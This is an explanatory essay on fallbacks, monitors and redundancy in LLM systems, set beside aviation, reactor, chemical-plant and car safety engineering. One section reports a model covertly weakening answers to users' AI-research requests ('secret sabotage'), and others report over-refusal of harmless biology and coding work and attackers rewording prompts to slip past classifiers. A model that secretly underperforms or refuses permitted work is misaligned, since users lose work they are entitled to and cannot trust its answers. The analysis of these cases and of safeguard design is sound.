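No single fallback is safe for every medical question. If a user asks how much of a prescribed drug to take, a wrong number could kill, while an hour's wait for a pharmacist usually does little harm. If a user describes crushing chest pain, a refusal could delay the ambulance, so a fixed message telling the user to call the emergency number is better than a refusal or an improvised answer. The system still has to tell these cases apart, so it makes sense to err on the side of showing the emergency message.

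A designer can easily mistake inaction for safety, as Nowaczyk's main example shows. An agent monitors the batteries in a fleet of electric vehicles and receives an alert that one battery is overheating. If all the checks pass, the agent can reduce the vehicle's power, a reversible step. If any check fails, it takes no action, explains why and calls a person. The vehicle then keeps running at full power with a hot battery until someone responds. Nowaczyk also lists reducing power as a possible default when the agent is uncertain, and that seems safer for this alert.

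### A simple controller in reserve

In 2001 Lui Sha published a general method for using a capable program that nobody can fully verify. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. For example, a program might sort lists with a fast but unverified routine, then run a simple check that the result is in order and contains the original numbers. If the check fails, a slower routine that has been proved correct sorts the list again. As long as the check works, the final list is correct no matter how often the fast routine makes mistakes. A recovery block has the same structure, but none of its alternates has to be proved correct.

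For machines that move, the method is called the *Simplex architecture*. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine but is not guaranteed to be safe. A much simpler, safe controller can stabilize the machine or stop it. A monitor watches the machine's state and switches to the safe controller when the machine nears an unsafe state.

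The monitor has to switch to the safe controller early enough for it to recover. Take a rover travelling at 2 metres per second whose brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 1 metre to stop, so if the monitor switches when an obstacle is 0.8 metres away, no safe controller can prevent a collision. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the rover can cover another 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor must apply the brakes while an obstacle is at least 1.2 metres away.

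Nesti's group tested the design on a rover, with limits on its speed and on how close it could get to obstacles, and on a pendulum that a rotating arm must keep upright. For the pendulum, they calculated the positions and speeds from which the safe controller could always restore balance, and let a neural network control the arm only while the pendulum stayed within that range. In both tests the fallback handled the network's unsafe behaviour. The group also ran the safe controller and the monitor in a separate, protected part of the computer, so that they would keep working if the software running the network crashed or was attacked.

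The monitor in these tests only had to decide whether the machine could still recover. When the physics is known, that is much easier than deciding whether the network's output was correct. A validator for text has no equivalent easier check. A monitor for a coding agent has a partial equivalent, because it can check whether a backup exists and whether the next command would destroy it, without knowing whether the command is a good idea.

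According to Foo's slides on Sha's paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, reliability depends less on how different the components are than on having a simple, reliable core. Teams that write several complex versions of a program assume that the versions will fail on different inputs. Simplex doesn't need that assumption, as long as someone has verified the simple core.

### Rules, solvers and second models

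Some recent systems keep to Sha's condition. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for engineering and space operations, in which learned models propose actions. A rules engine compares each consequential action with hard physical limits and can veto it. A validated program, such as an airflow solver or orbit calculator, then confirms or rejects the result. Language models translate people's instructions and help people review evidence, but make no consequential decisions. The validated program always makes the final decision, whereas in Simplex the safe controller takes over only when the system is close to leaving its safe operating range.

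In one application, GURU set up airflow simulations for aircraft shapes that were new to it. The share that converged, or settled on a stable solution, rose from under 1% to 74% over 100 cases with one attempt each. That result shows the workflow is useful, and a failure to converge is at least visible, but it is little evidence of how often the checks prevent harm. A solver can also correctly solve a problem that was set up wrongly, for instance if a model has entered the wrong airspeed and the value is within the permitted limits. Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for the company that makes GURU, present reactor control only as a future extension.

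The airline could use the same approach for part of its work. Whether a customer can claim a bereavement refund depends on a few facts, such as the date of travel, and a short program can apply the rule to them. The approach would not work for a complaint about a rude steward, because there is no rule to apply.

Developers often use another LLM instead, and its accuracy depends on why the program called it. In the earlier example, two separately written programs each failed on 12.5% of inputs, but the second failed on 53% of the inputs where the first had failed. A fallback model like that second program would answer 12.5% of questions wrongly during an outage, when it receives the ordinary mix of questions. When the fallback model is called because a validator has correctly rejected the first model's answer, it receives mostly hard questions and would get more than half of them wrong. Developers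 therefore learn little about how a fallback model will perform after failed checks by testing it on ordinary traffic.

### Claude Fable 5 and the model behind it

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 uses a second LLM as its fallback for a different reason. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, but judged its skills in cybersecurity and biology too dangerous to offer everyone. Classifiers screened for requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, or *distillation*, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. The system sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

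Anthropic said it chose this arrangement because an answer from Opus is far more useful than a refusal from Fable. It had also tuned the classifiers to flag some harmless requests so it could release the model sooner. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the fallback model is safer because it is less capable and can't give a malicious user as much help. The design resembles Simplex, where the safe controller also has fewer abilities. But using a weaker model doesn't ensure that the answer is correct, and Opus has its own classifiers because it could also do some harm.

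*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a safeguard that was hidden from users. When Fable detected requests about building frontier AI models, it would still respond, but less effectively. A paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document disclosed this safeguard, which Anthropic estimated would affect 0.03% of traffic.

Critics objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. By the next day the company had apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible, which addressed Ball's complaint but not Howard's. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*,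 welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

Willison also reproduces Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so Anthropic expected very few false alarms. The argument has some merit, since visible refusals let an attacker check whether each new wording worked. But honest users who don't know that Fable has weakened an answer can't report a false alarm, so even Anthropic would have had trouble counting them.

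The other main complaint was false alarms. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" in a post that otherwise praised the model. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities, and before restoring the model in July, Anthropic trained a classifier to block their technique. The classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging than before. It deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still obtains nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a *safety margin*.

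In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. Since then, users should have seen far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms or lab results, which the original classifier often flagged. Anthropic reports that a later version, Fable 5.1, raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though its classifiers still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

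None of these figures is a false-alarm rate. The 5% counts sessions with any fallback, justified or not, and Anthropic hasn't said what share of them were harmless. The average also doesn't show which users were affected. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that in tests by the firm Vals AI, Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A virologist would therefore have had few answers from Fable, even though a novelist might never have seen a fallback.

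Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current rules for switching models when classifiers flag a request. Requests for offensive cybersecurity techniques go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 handles biology research that could be used for good or harm, and a narrow set of frontier AI development tasks. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so text the user didn't type can trigger a switch. If a user turns switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

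Fallbacks can form a chain. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 has its own classifiers and passes flagged requests to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 also blocks the request, the user has to reword it or, for some professional work, apply for wider access.

### Why it matters which model answered

In June, professional testers of Fable had trouble telling which model had produced their results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its index fell back from Fable to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers who used it had to search the logs to separate the two models' work.

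A fallback model can greatly change a benchmark score. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI gave Fable 93.2% when Opus answered the refused questions and 55.6% when each refusal counted as a failure. If the two scores come from the same answers, Opus supplied about 40% of the right answers in the higher one. The higher score measures the two models together, which is what a user with the fallback switched on would get. A program without the fallback would get the lower score.

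Developers also need to know which model wrote each answer so they can maintain the system. An unannounced change of model can immediately make a validator's measured miss rate wrong. If wrong answers become more common, developers can't find the cause without this information.

Anthropic's interface now names the responding model in every reply and adds a marker where one model takes over from another. For about an hour after a fallback, the server may send later requests in that conversation straight to the second model, and those replies have no marker because no model refused. A program that checks only for markers would wrongly attribute them to Fable.

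Switching models in the middle of an answer can also lose information. If the program displays text as it arrives, the second model continues from the text already written but doesn't receive the first model's private reasoning. In an agent, the second model may therefore lack the reasons for what the first one wrote.

### When the model declines to answer

A model can also decline to answer, which turns a possible undetected failure into a detected one. Testers can measure how readily a model declines by taking the questions it did not answer correctly and calculating the share it answered wrongly instead of declining.

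A low rate of wrong answers isn't enough reason to choose a model, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, while model B answers 45% correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. A gives a wrong answer to 18% of all questions and B to 2.2%. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, A is the better choice. B becomes better once a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

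How sure a system should be before it answers depends on the harm of silence as well as the harm of error. Let W be the harm of a wrong answer, R the harm of giving none, and p the chance that the answer is right. Answering does less expected harm when (1 − p)W is smaller than R, or

p > 1 − R/W.

A wrong drug dose might be 100 times as harmful as a delay, so the adviser should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. If a wrong answer would do only twice as much harm as silence, 50% is enough. The rule needs a reliable estimate of the probability that the answer is right, but the agents that Rabanser's group tested often couldn't distinguish their successes from their failures. A model given last year's refund policy would have a page that plainly supported its answer, and so no reason to abstain.

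### Handing over to a person

Developers pass a failed case to a person when no other fallback seems adequate. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied control rooms, explained why this often disappoints. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Experiments on attention had shown that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The operator also loses skill through lack of practice, but taking over when something unusual has gone wrong requires more skill than normal operation.

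The paid testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands also became less watchful, rejecting fewer of those commands the longer a session lasted. An assistant that calls a person only after a failed check partly avoids this problem, because nobody has to watch the successful cases, but it doesn't prevent the loss of skill.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) found signs of lost skill among doctors at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced an AI system that spots growths, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations done without the system. The patients in the two periods may have differed, and the system was not a language model, but the doctors were experienced and the change took only months.

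With LLMs, some of the clearest evidence concerns people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but in a later exam without GPT-4, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers largely removed the harm. If an airline hires new staff to handle the assistant's failures but lets them draft every reply with the same assistant, they might not learn to manage without it.

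Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or at least practise on a simulator. To keep its staff in practice, the airline could send them some of the routine questions as well as the failures. Bainbridge also noted that operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for what it was doing. Staff who take over a long conversation while a frustrated customer waits don't have that time, so the assistant should pass on the policy passages and the reason the check failed along with the question.

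Staff time can also run out when customers need it. Suppose the airline gets 10,000 questions on an ordinary day, 5% go to staff, and staff spend six minutes on each. That takes 50 hours of work. On the day of a storm, three times as many questions arrive, and 15% go to staff because more of them are unusual. The airline then needs 450 hours of work, and the storm may also prevent some staff from working.

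## How other industries arrange redundancy and protection

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors, chemical plants and cars have long had to plan for events that disable a backup just when it is needed. They expect evidence that a backup won't fail along with the main system, and tests showing that it still works. Developers of LLM systems have adopted many of the same methods, usually without that evidence.

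### Flight-control computers

In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. Certification rules forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, and they limit catastrophic combinations of failures to about one per billion flight hours. In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris divide the task into two requirements: no computer may ever send a wrong command, and at least one must always be able to send a correct one.

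Each Airbus flight-control computer has a command channel, which calculates how to move a control surface, and a monitoring channel with different software, which checks the result. If the two channels' results differ significantly, the computer disconnects its outputs and a standby computer takes over almost at once. On the A340-600, four computers can take over pitch control in turn this way. One is enough to fly the aircraft, and three would meet the safety target. Airbus fitted the fourth so that the aircraft could take off with one already out of order.

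The four computers are of two types, with different processors and different software. The secondary type does less (it has no protection against flying too slowly or too steeply, for example), so its program is simpler and leaves less room for faults. Two incidents showed the value of using different types. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the heat disabled both computers of one type, because a batch contained a component that couldn't withstand the specified temperature. On an A340 flight, an unusual fault in a single component temporarily stopped all three primary computers.

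Airbus has to work to keep the two types different. As the number of chip suppliers shrank, two teams choosing parts separately became more likely to choose some of the same ones, so the teams now agree in advance to choose different ones. Two LLMs from different companies may similarly share training text, but a developer who buys them usually can't check, because companies rarely publish what text they trained on.

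Boeing's 777 relies more on voting. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes its three primary flight computers, each with three processors ("lanes"). Each computer calculates a command, compares it with the other two computers' commands and passes on the middle value. The computers also use the middle value from sensors, so if three altimeters read 200, 205 and 500 feet, they use 205. If one altimeter has already failed and the remaining two disagree, the computers ignore both. Middle-value voting doesn't require checking whether two answers match, so an LLM system could use it for numbers such as refund amounts, though not for sentences.

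Bartley calls the nine lanes identical, but Y. C. Yeh, the Boeing engineer who published the best-known account of the design in 1996, says the three lanes in each computer have processors from different makers, with a different compiler for each. All nine lanes run programs compiled from the same source code, because Boeing had decided against separately written versions. The design therefore protects better against a faulty chip or compiler than against a mistake in the program. The protection against program mistakes is a direct mode, in which simpler electronics move the control surfaces without using the flight computers' commands.

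### Shutting down a reactor

A reactor, unlike an aircraft, has a safe state that it can reach in seconds. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training text, describes how high pressure triggers a shutdown. Four channels each measure the pressure in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, and compare it with a limit of 2,385 pounds per square inch. When any two of the four readings exceed the limit, the logic opens a circuit breaker, which cuts the power holding up the control rods, and they fall into the core.

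Under the two-out-of-four rule, one broken channel can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one. Technicians can test a channel while the reactor runs. They first set it to count as a vote for shutdown, so during the test any one of the other three can shut the reactor down. The channels have separate sensors, cable routes, cabinets and power supplies. Each of two sets of logic controls its own breaker, and opening either breaker shuts the reactor down. A channel that loses power counts as a vote for shutdown.

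Even so, both breakers stuck at the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, after the logic had correctly signaled a shutdown. The operators shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. Their switch worked because it also energized a second kind of coil in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not use. The NRC later had plants connect the automatic signal to both coils. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes this arrangement.

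Voting can't correct a mistake in software that all four channels run. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) warns of three sources of shared failure in digital systems: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and unnoticed connections. According to the guidance, traditional design analysis can't predict how likely such a failure is, so an applicant has to assume that it happens and work out how the plant would respond.

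If the result would be unacceptable, the plant needs a diverse backup, with documented reasons why the same cause is unlikely to disable it. The backup may do a different job from the failed system and need not meet the highest quality grade. It may be an operator with a switch if there is time. *Development, Application and Licensing of FPGA Based Safety Systems*, by Tuite and Carvajal of Westinghouse, describes a backup of this kind that the company installed at the Sanmen and Haiyang reactors in China. It uses programmable logic chips, which allow a simpler design than an ordinary processor. Since 2023, applicants have also been able to argue that a particular shared failure adds too little risk to need a backup.

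Nuclear engineers have no proven way to measure diversity either. The guidance mentions a published scoring method, but warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that it should not be the sole basis for a decision. Engineers don't need a score if they assume that the redundant parts will fail together, and an LLM developer can make the same assumption. Suppose all five of the airline's answers are wrong, and the validator and the classifier pass them. A customer may lose a fare if the assistant can only give information, but if it can also pay refunds, the loss is unlimited unless a separate program caps the payments.

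### Protection layers and dormant equipment

Chemical plants and refineries use several protections to keep a fault from causing an accident. Engineers count a protection as an *independent protection layer* only if it could stop the accident alone, doesn't depend on the other layers or on whatever caused the fault, and can be audited. They then multiply the layers' failure probabilities to estimate the chance that all of them fail.

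Suppose that a control fault would overfill a petrol tank once in ten years. An operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and a separate shut-off valve fails on one demand in 200. The tank then overflows about once in 20,000 years. Now suppose that the alarm and the valve both rely on one level gauge, which is stuck on 1% of demands. The tank overflows about once in 950 years. (All these figures are invented.)

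The international standard IEC 61508 grades automatic protections by *safety integrity level* (SIL). For equipment that acts only occasionally, the bands are:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Anthropic's auto mode classifier misses 17% of overeager actions, too many for even the lowest SIL band. A low miss rate alone wouldn't earn it a SIL rating, because the standard also sets requirements for how engineers specify, design and check the equipment. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, allows an ordinary control system without a SIL rating to count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk, however well it seems to work.

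A shut-off valve may sit unused for years and can rust in place without anyone noticing, so engineers test it at fixed intervals. If the valve fails unnoticed once in 50 years on average and engineers test it every year, it is out of action about 1% of the time. Testing every three months reduces this to 0.25%. After ten years without a test, the chance that it no longer works is 18%.

The timing of tests also affects how often two valves fail together, because each valve is most likely to be dead just before its test. If technicians test both on the same day each year, both are dead about 0.0133% of the time, more than the 0.01% from multiplying 1% by 1%. Testing them six months apart lowers this to 0.0083%. Same-day testing produces Eckhardt and Lee's variance effect and staggered testing produces Littlewood and Miller's negative covariance, with time since the last test in place of input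 difficulty. Neither figure includes shared causes of failure such as corrosive fluid, which would usually matter more.

At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling. A separate high-level switch that should have stopped the flow was not working, and the overflow led to one of the largest explosions in peacetime Europe.

### Dividing a requirement between two parts of a car

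The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, requires engineers to rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could keep control. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Engineers may divide a requirement between two elements if either one alone would satisfy it. A level D requirement can become two at level B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one with no safety rating.

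For example, an electric steering lock must never engage while the car is moving. A controller operates the lock, and a separate circuit cuts the lock's power above walking pace. Before developing each element to level B, engineers must analyse *dependent failures*, checking whether one cause could defeat both elements and whether the failure of one could disable the other. If both take the car's speed from the same sensor, a reading stuck at zero defeats both, so the standard doesn't permit the split. It doesn't normally permit the split for two copies of one program either.

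This usefully puts the burden of proof on engineers, who must argue for independence before they can use the easier requirements. An LLM developer who adds a second model, by contrast, usually assumes it helps and may never check.

### Ariane 501

On June 4, 1996, Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. It carried two identical units that measured its position and movement, one in use and one on standby. Both ran the same program, which failed when a number related to horizontal speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value its storage space could hold. Each unit treated the error as a hardware fault and shut itself down. The standby had failed 72 milliseconds before the main computer tried to switch to it. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data, and the engines swung the rocket sideways.

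The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly. Its programmers had protected four of seven risky conversions and left the other three because those values had seemed certain to stay within range on Ariane 4's path. The inquiry board criticized an assumption throughout the Ariane programme that equipment failures would be random. Shutting down the failed unit and switching to a healthy copy is the right response to a random fault, but a systematic fault stops the copy as well.

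The calculation that failed also served no purpose after lift-off. If the program had ignored the error, the rocket could have flown on. The protective check in effect raised a false alarm, and its response, shutting down the unit, was safe only if another unit still worked.

A second sample from an LLM may differ from the first, so it is a somewhat better backup than Ariane's standby unit, except when the fault is systematic.

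### The 737 MAX

One Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor on the fuselage indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

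In its safety assessment, Boeing had relied on the pilots as the backup, assuming without a realistic test that they would recognize the problem and respond within seconds. The manuals given to the first crew did not explain MCAS, and several other warnings were sounding at once.

In the corrected design, MCAS compares both sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The comparison can't show which sensor is wrong, but it doesn't have to, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The airline's refund program could follow the same rule by looking up the fare in two separate records and sending the case to a person if the records differ. Generating five answers from one retrieved page is closer to the original MCAS design, which relied on a single sensor.

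### Whether redundancy causes accidents

Some sociologists and political scientists argue that adding protections can make a system more dangerous. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and where trouble spreads too fast to stop. Safety devices add parts and interactions. One of his examples is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where designers added metal plates as a late safety measure. In 1966 one of the plates came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

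Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied the argument to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if contact with the base was lost, the crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed it. In 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If there had been a nuclear explosion, commanders might have mistaken the accident for the attack that the bomber was there to report.

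Sagan later set out three ways redundancy can backfire. The extra parts can introduce a failure that affects the whole system. People can leave the work to one another, as when two guards each expect the other to watch. And an organization that feels safer can take bigger risks. The first two occur in LLM systems. A validator's false alarms can lead a model to abandon right answers, and users of coding agents approve nearly every action they are asked about. The third could plausibly occur when a company gives an assistant more powers after adding a classifier, though nobody seems to have measured it.

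Airliner accident rates are evidence against this argument. Airbus' *Accident Rates* compares aircraft that have fly-by-wire and automatic limits on dangerous manoeuvres with the generation before them. Fatal accidents from loss of control in flight are 91% less frequent in the newer generation. These aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025 and had no such accident in the last ten years. The software and duplicated equipment added complexity, but on this evidence they prevented far more accidents than they caused.

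The comparison comes from a manufacturer of such aircraft, and the two generations also differ in other equipment and perhaps in the airlines that fly them, so the whole 91% can't be attributed to the limits. The 737 MAX has no comparable limits and is classed with the older generation, so its crashes don't count against the newer one. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* warns the industry against complacency as traffic grows. Perrow accepted that aviation was unusually safe for such a complex system. He thought this was because flights are so numerous that experience builds up quickly, crashes are impossible to hide, and influential people fly. Redundancy in aviation worked alongside investigation and retraining. A company that adds three validators to a chatbot adds complexity immediately, but still has to set up its own equivalents of those practices.

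### The comparison with LLM systems

| | Established practice | LLM systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Required behaviour fixed before building | A prompt, some documents and examples |
| Known safe state | Rods down, valve shut, simpler flight mode | Clear for answering questions, often unclear for an agent in mid-task |
| Simple checker | A limit on a measured quantity | Available for formats, amounts and proofs; otherwise another model |
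| Demonstrated independence | Separate parts and a documented analysis | Rarely measured, and low where researchers have measured it |
| Tested fallback | Tests at fixed intervals | Easy to test, with little published evidence |
| Controlled changes | Fresh checks before each change | Models, prompts and documents can change within a day |
| Incident reporting | Public investigations and confidential reports | Mostly at the company's discretion |
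| Deliberate attack | Restricted access and isolated networks | The public can write directly to the model |

The specification explains much of the rest of the table. Airbus engineers write their specifications in a graphical language in which every symbol has a formal definition, so a simulator can run the specification and a tool can turn much of it into code. Nobody can formally define a good reply to a bereaved customer. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests specifying the boundary around the model instead, with a contract that states which inputs the model is meant to handle, which outputs it may give, and when it must report that it doesn't know. The airline could require that a refund never exceed the fare paid, and leave the wording of the apology unspecified.

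Such a boundary also makes a simple checker possible. Instruments can detect danger in a reactor by measuring a few quantities, and some of an agent's actions have similar quantities, such as the amount of a payment or the number of records a command would delete. For these actions, the developer can copy the car industry's most uneven split by making a short program responsible for the whole safety requirement and not relying on the model for any of it. The analogy fails when the checker must judge whether free text is true, because the best available checker may be as complicated as the model it checks.

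Grosvenor and colleagues observe that a second model often shares the first one's training lineage and blind spots. They sell a competing design, but Kohli's finding that nine judges were worth about two independent votes supports their claim. LLM developers can measure this overlap more easily than nuclear engineers can, because models fail often enough for a test of 1,000 labelled questions to show how much two models' failures overlap, whereas a reactor protection system may never fail on a real demand. Reducing the overlap is difficult because developers can't remove the shared training text from a model as Airbus can replace a shared chip.

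A fallback model that is rarely used can stop working without anyone noticing, like a valve that nobody has opened for years. Its access key may have expired, or its provider may have changed the format of its replies. A developer can send it 1% of ordinary traffic to check that it answers. The developer can also give the validator some of the current model's real mistakes each day to check that it still rejects them. Airbus similarly keeps its standby computers powered so that dormant faults appear before anyone needs the computers.

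Traverse and colleagues describe a method for testing changes that LLM developers could adopt with little modification. Engineers record test scenarios, rerun them on each new version of the specification and compare the results with the old ones. An airline could rerun last month's questions before it accepts a new model. It would need to run them several times and compare the share of wrong answers, since the wording will vary even if the model hasn't changed. It would also need to treat an edited policy page as a change to the system, which few companies would think to do.

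Incident reporting is less developed for LLMs. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes. Accident investigators also publish their findings, which is how engineers know what happened to Ariane 501. Companies that run LLMs seldom publish their near misses. Anthropic's descriptions of the branches its agent tried to delete are an exception, though the company chose what to release.

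The reliability calculations of older industries transfer worst to deliberate attacks, because an attacker, unlike rust in a pair of valves, searches for the one condition that will defeat both safeguards. Suppose two classifiers each miss 1% of harmful requests and fail independently, so that both miss one request in 10,000. An attacker who can try 10,000 different wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that passes both, and can then reuse it. Nuclear plants can protect a safety system with a device that lets data flow only outwards, which NRC staff would accept. An assistant can't use such a device because it has to read what strangers send. A separate limit on what the assistant can do afterwards still works, whatever the stranger wrote.

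### What is easier with language models

Copying a model costs almost nothing. Airbus tests its flight controls on a rig with all the real equipment and on up to four instrumented aircraft, whereas a developer can measure θ(x) for a question by asking a model that question 1,000 times in an afternoon. A new model can also answer live questions alongside the old one for a month, with customers seeing only the old one's replies. A correction reaches every copy at once, while an airline has to modify its aircraft one by one.

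LLM systems also record nearly everything as text, including the retrieved pages, the rejected answers and each checker's verdict. If a system issues a wrong refund, for example, an engineer can see that it retrieved last year's policy and run the case again without that page. Air accident investigators often have to infer what went wrong from wreckage and flight recorders.

The model's written reasoning is a less dependable record. Grosvenor and colleagues cite Thore Graepel, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He argues that a trustworthy system needs an account of how it actually reached its conclusion, rather than a story composed afterwards, and that a model's written steps don't provide that account because they come from the same process as the answer. The steps can still suggest what to check. For example, if they quote a 90-day rule, someone can search the documents for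 it.

### Standards and law

Standards bodies are still adapting their rules to machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, is a technical report that offers guidance rather than requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around equipment that AI controls, and AI used as a tool to develop safety functions. The report discusses supervision, switching to a backup, redundancy and diversity. It lists the lack of a prior specification as one obstacle to verification, and warns that continuous improvement gradually moves a model's behaviour away from what testers examined. The report defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, so it does not cover errors such as a wrong answer about a refund.

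Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the notice for the first part from the German standards body DIN, lists nearly the same three uses of AI and adds verification to the third use. BSI, the British standards body, mentions general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The third part of TS 22440, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft when comments closed on April 11, 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

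In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles*, also called ISO/PAS 8800. It covers AI in road vehicles and includes guidance on applying ISO 26262 to developing AI systems. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The agency proposed more detailed provisions in November 2025. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use, which are harder to approve. Grosvenor's group wrote in 2026 that a joint American and European process standard for airborne AI was still in development. They also report that the FAA began using AI in an airspace management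 system in September 2026, with controllers still responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

Traverse (2026), one of the engineers behind Airbus fly-by-wire, describes three roles AI might take in the cockpit. His slides for a May 2026 meeting, *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, list an adviser that handles radio messages and searches documents, a virtual co-pilot that could land the aircraft if the crew were incapacitated, and a "savior" that invents a solution in an extreme emergency. He suggests assurance level C for the first and B for the other two, each with a question mark, whereas flight-control software has to meet level A. The two emergency roles would need less assurance than the flight controls partly because the aircraft would rarely depend on them, and the same reasoning applies to protection layers. However, a system that acts only in emergencies also accumulates very little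 operating experience.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest of any law to requiring redundancy and similar protections in LLM systems. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep them appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. Redundancy is optional, since the article says only that robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans. The article also doesn't require evidence that a backup fails independently of the main system. A provider could therefore cite three copies of one model, which would not normally pass the car industry's analysis of dependent failures. The article is stricter about attacks. Where appropriate, providers must address threats that include manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

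As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety approval from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, so providers need to check the amended text before relying on the original dates. The airline's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk. The Act would require the airline to tell customers they are dealing with an AI, but not to give that AI a fallback.

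## What can be claimed about the finished system

Suppose the airline wants to tell a regulator how often a wrong answer gets past every check in its finished assistant. A few thousand labelled test questions can support a claim of about one in 1,000. Much stronger claims need either an impractical amount of testing or a component simple enough to have no faults. Most of the evidence no longer applies once the system changes.

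### What a run of clean tests shows

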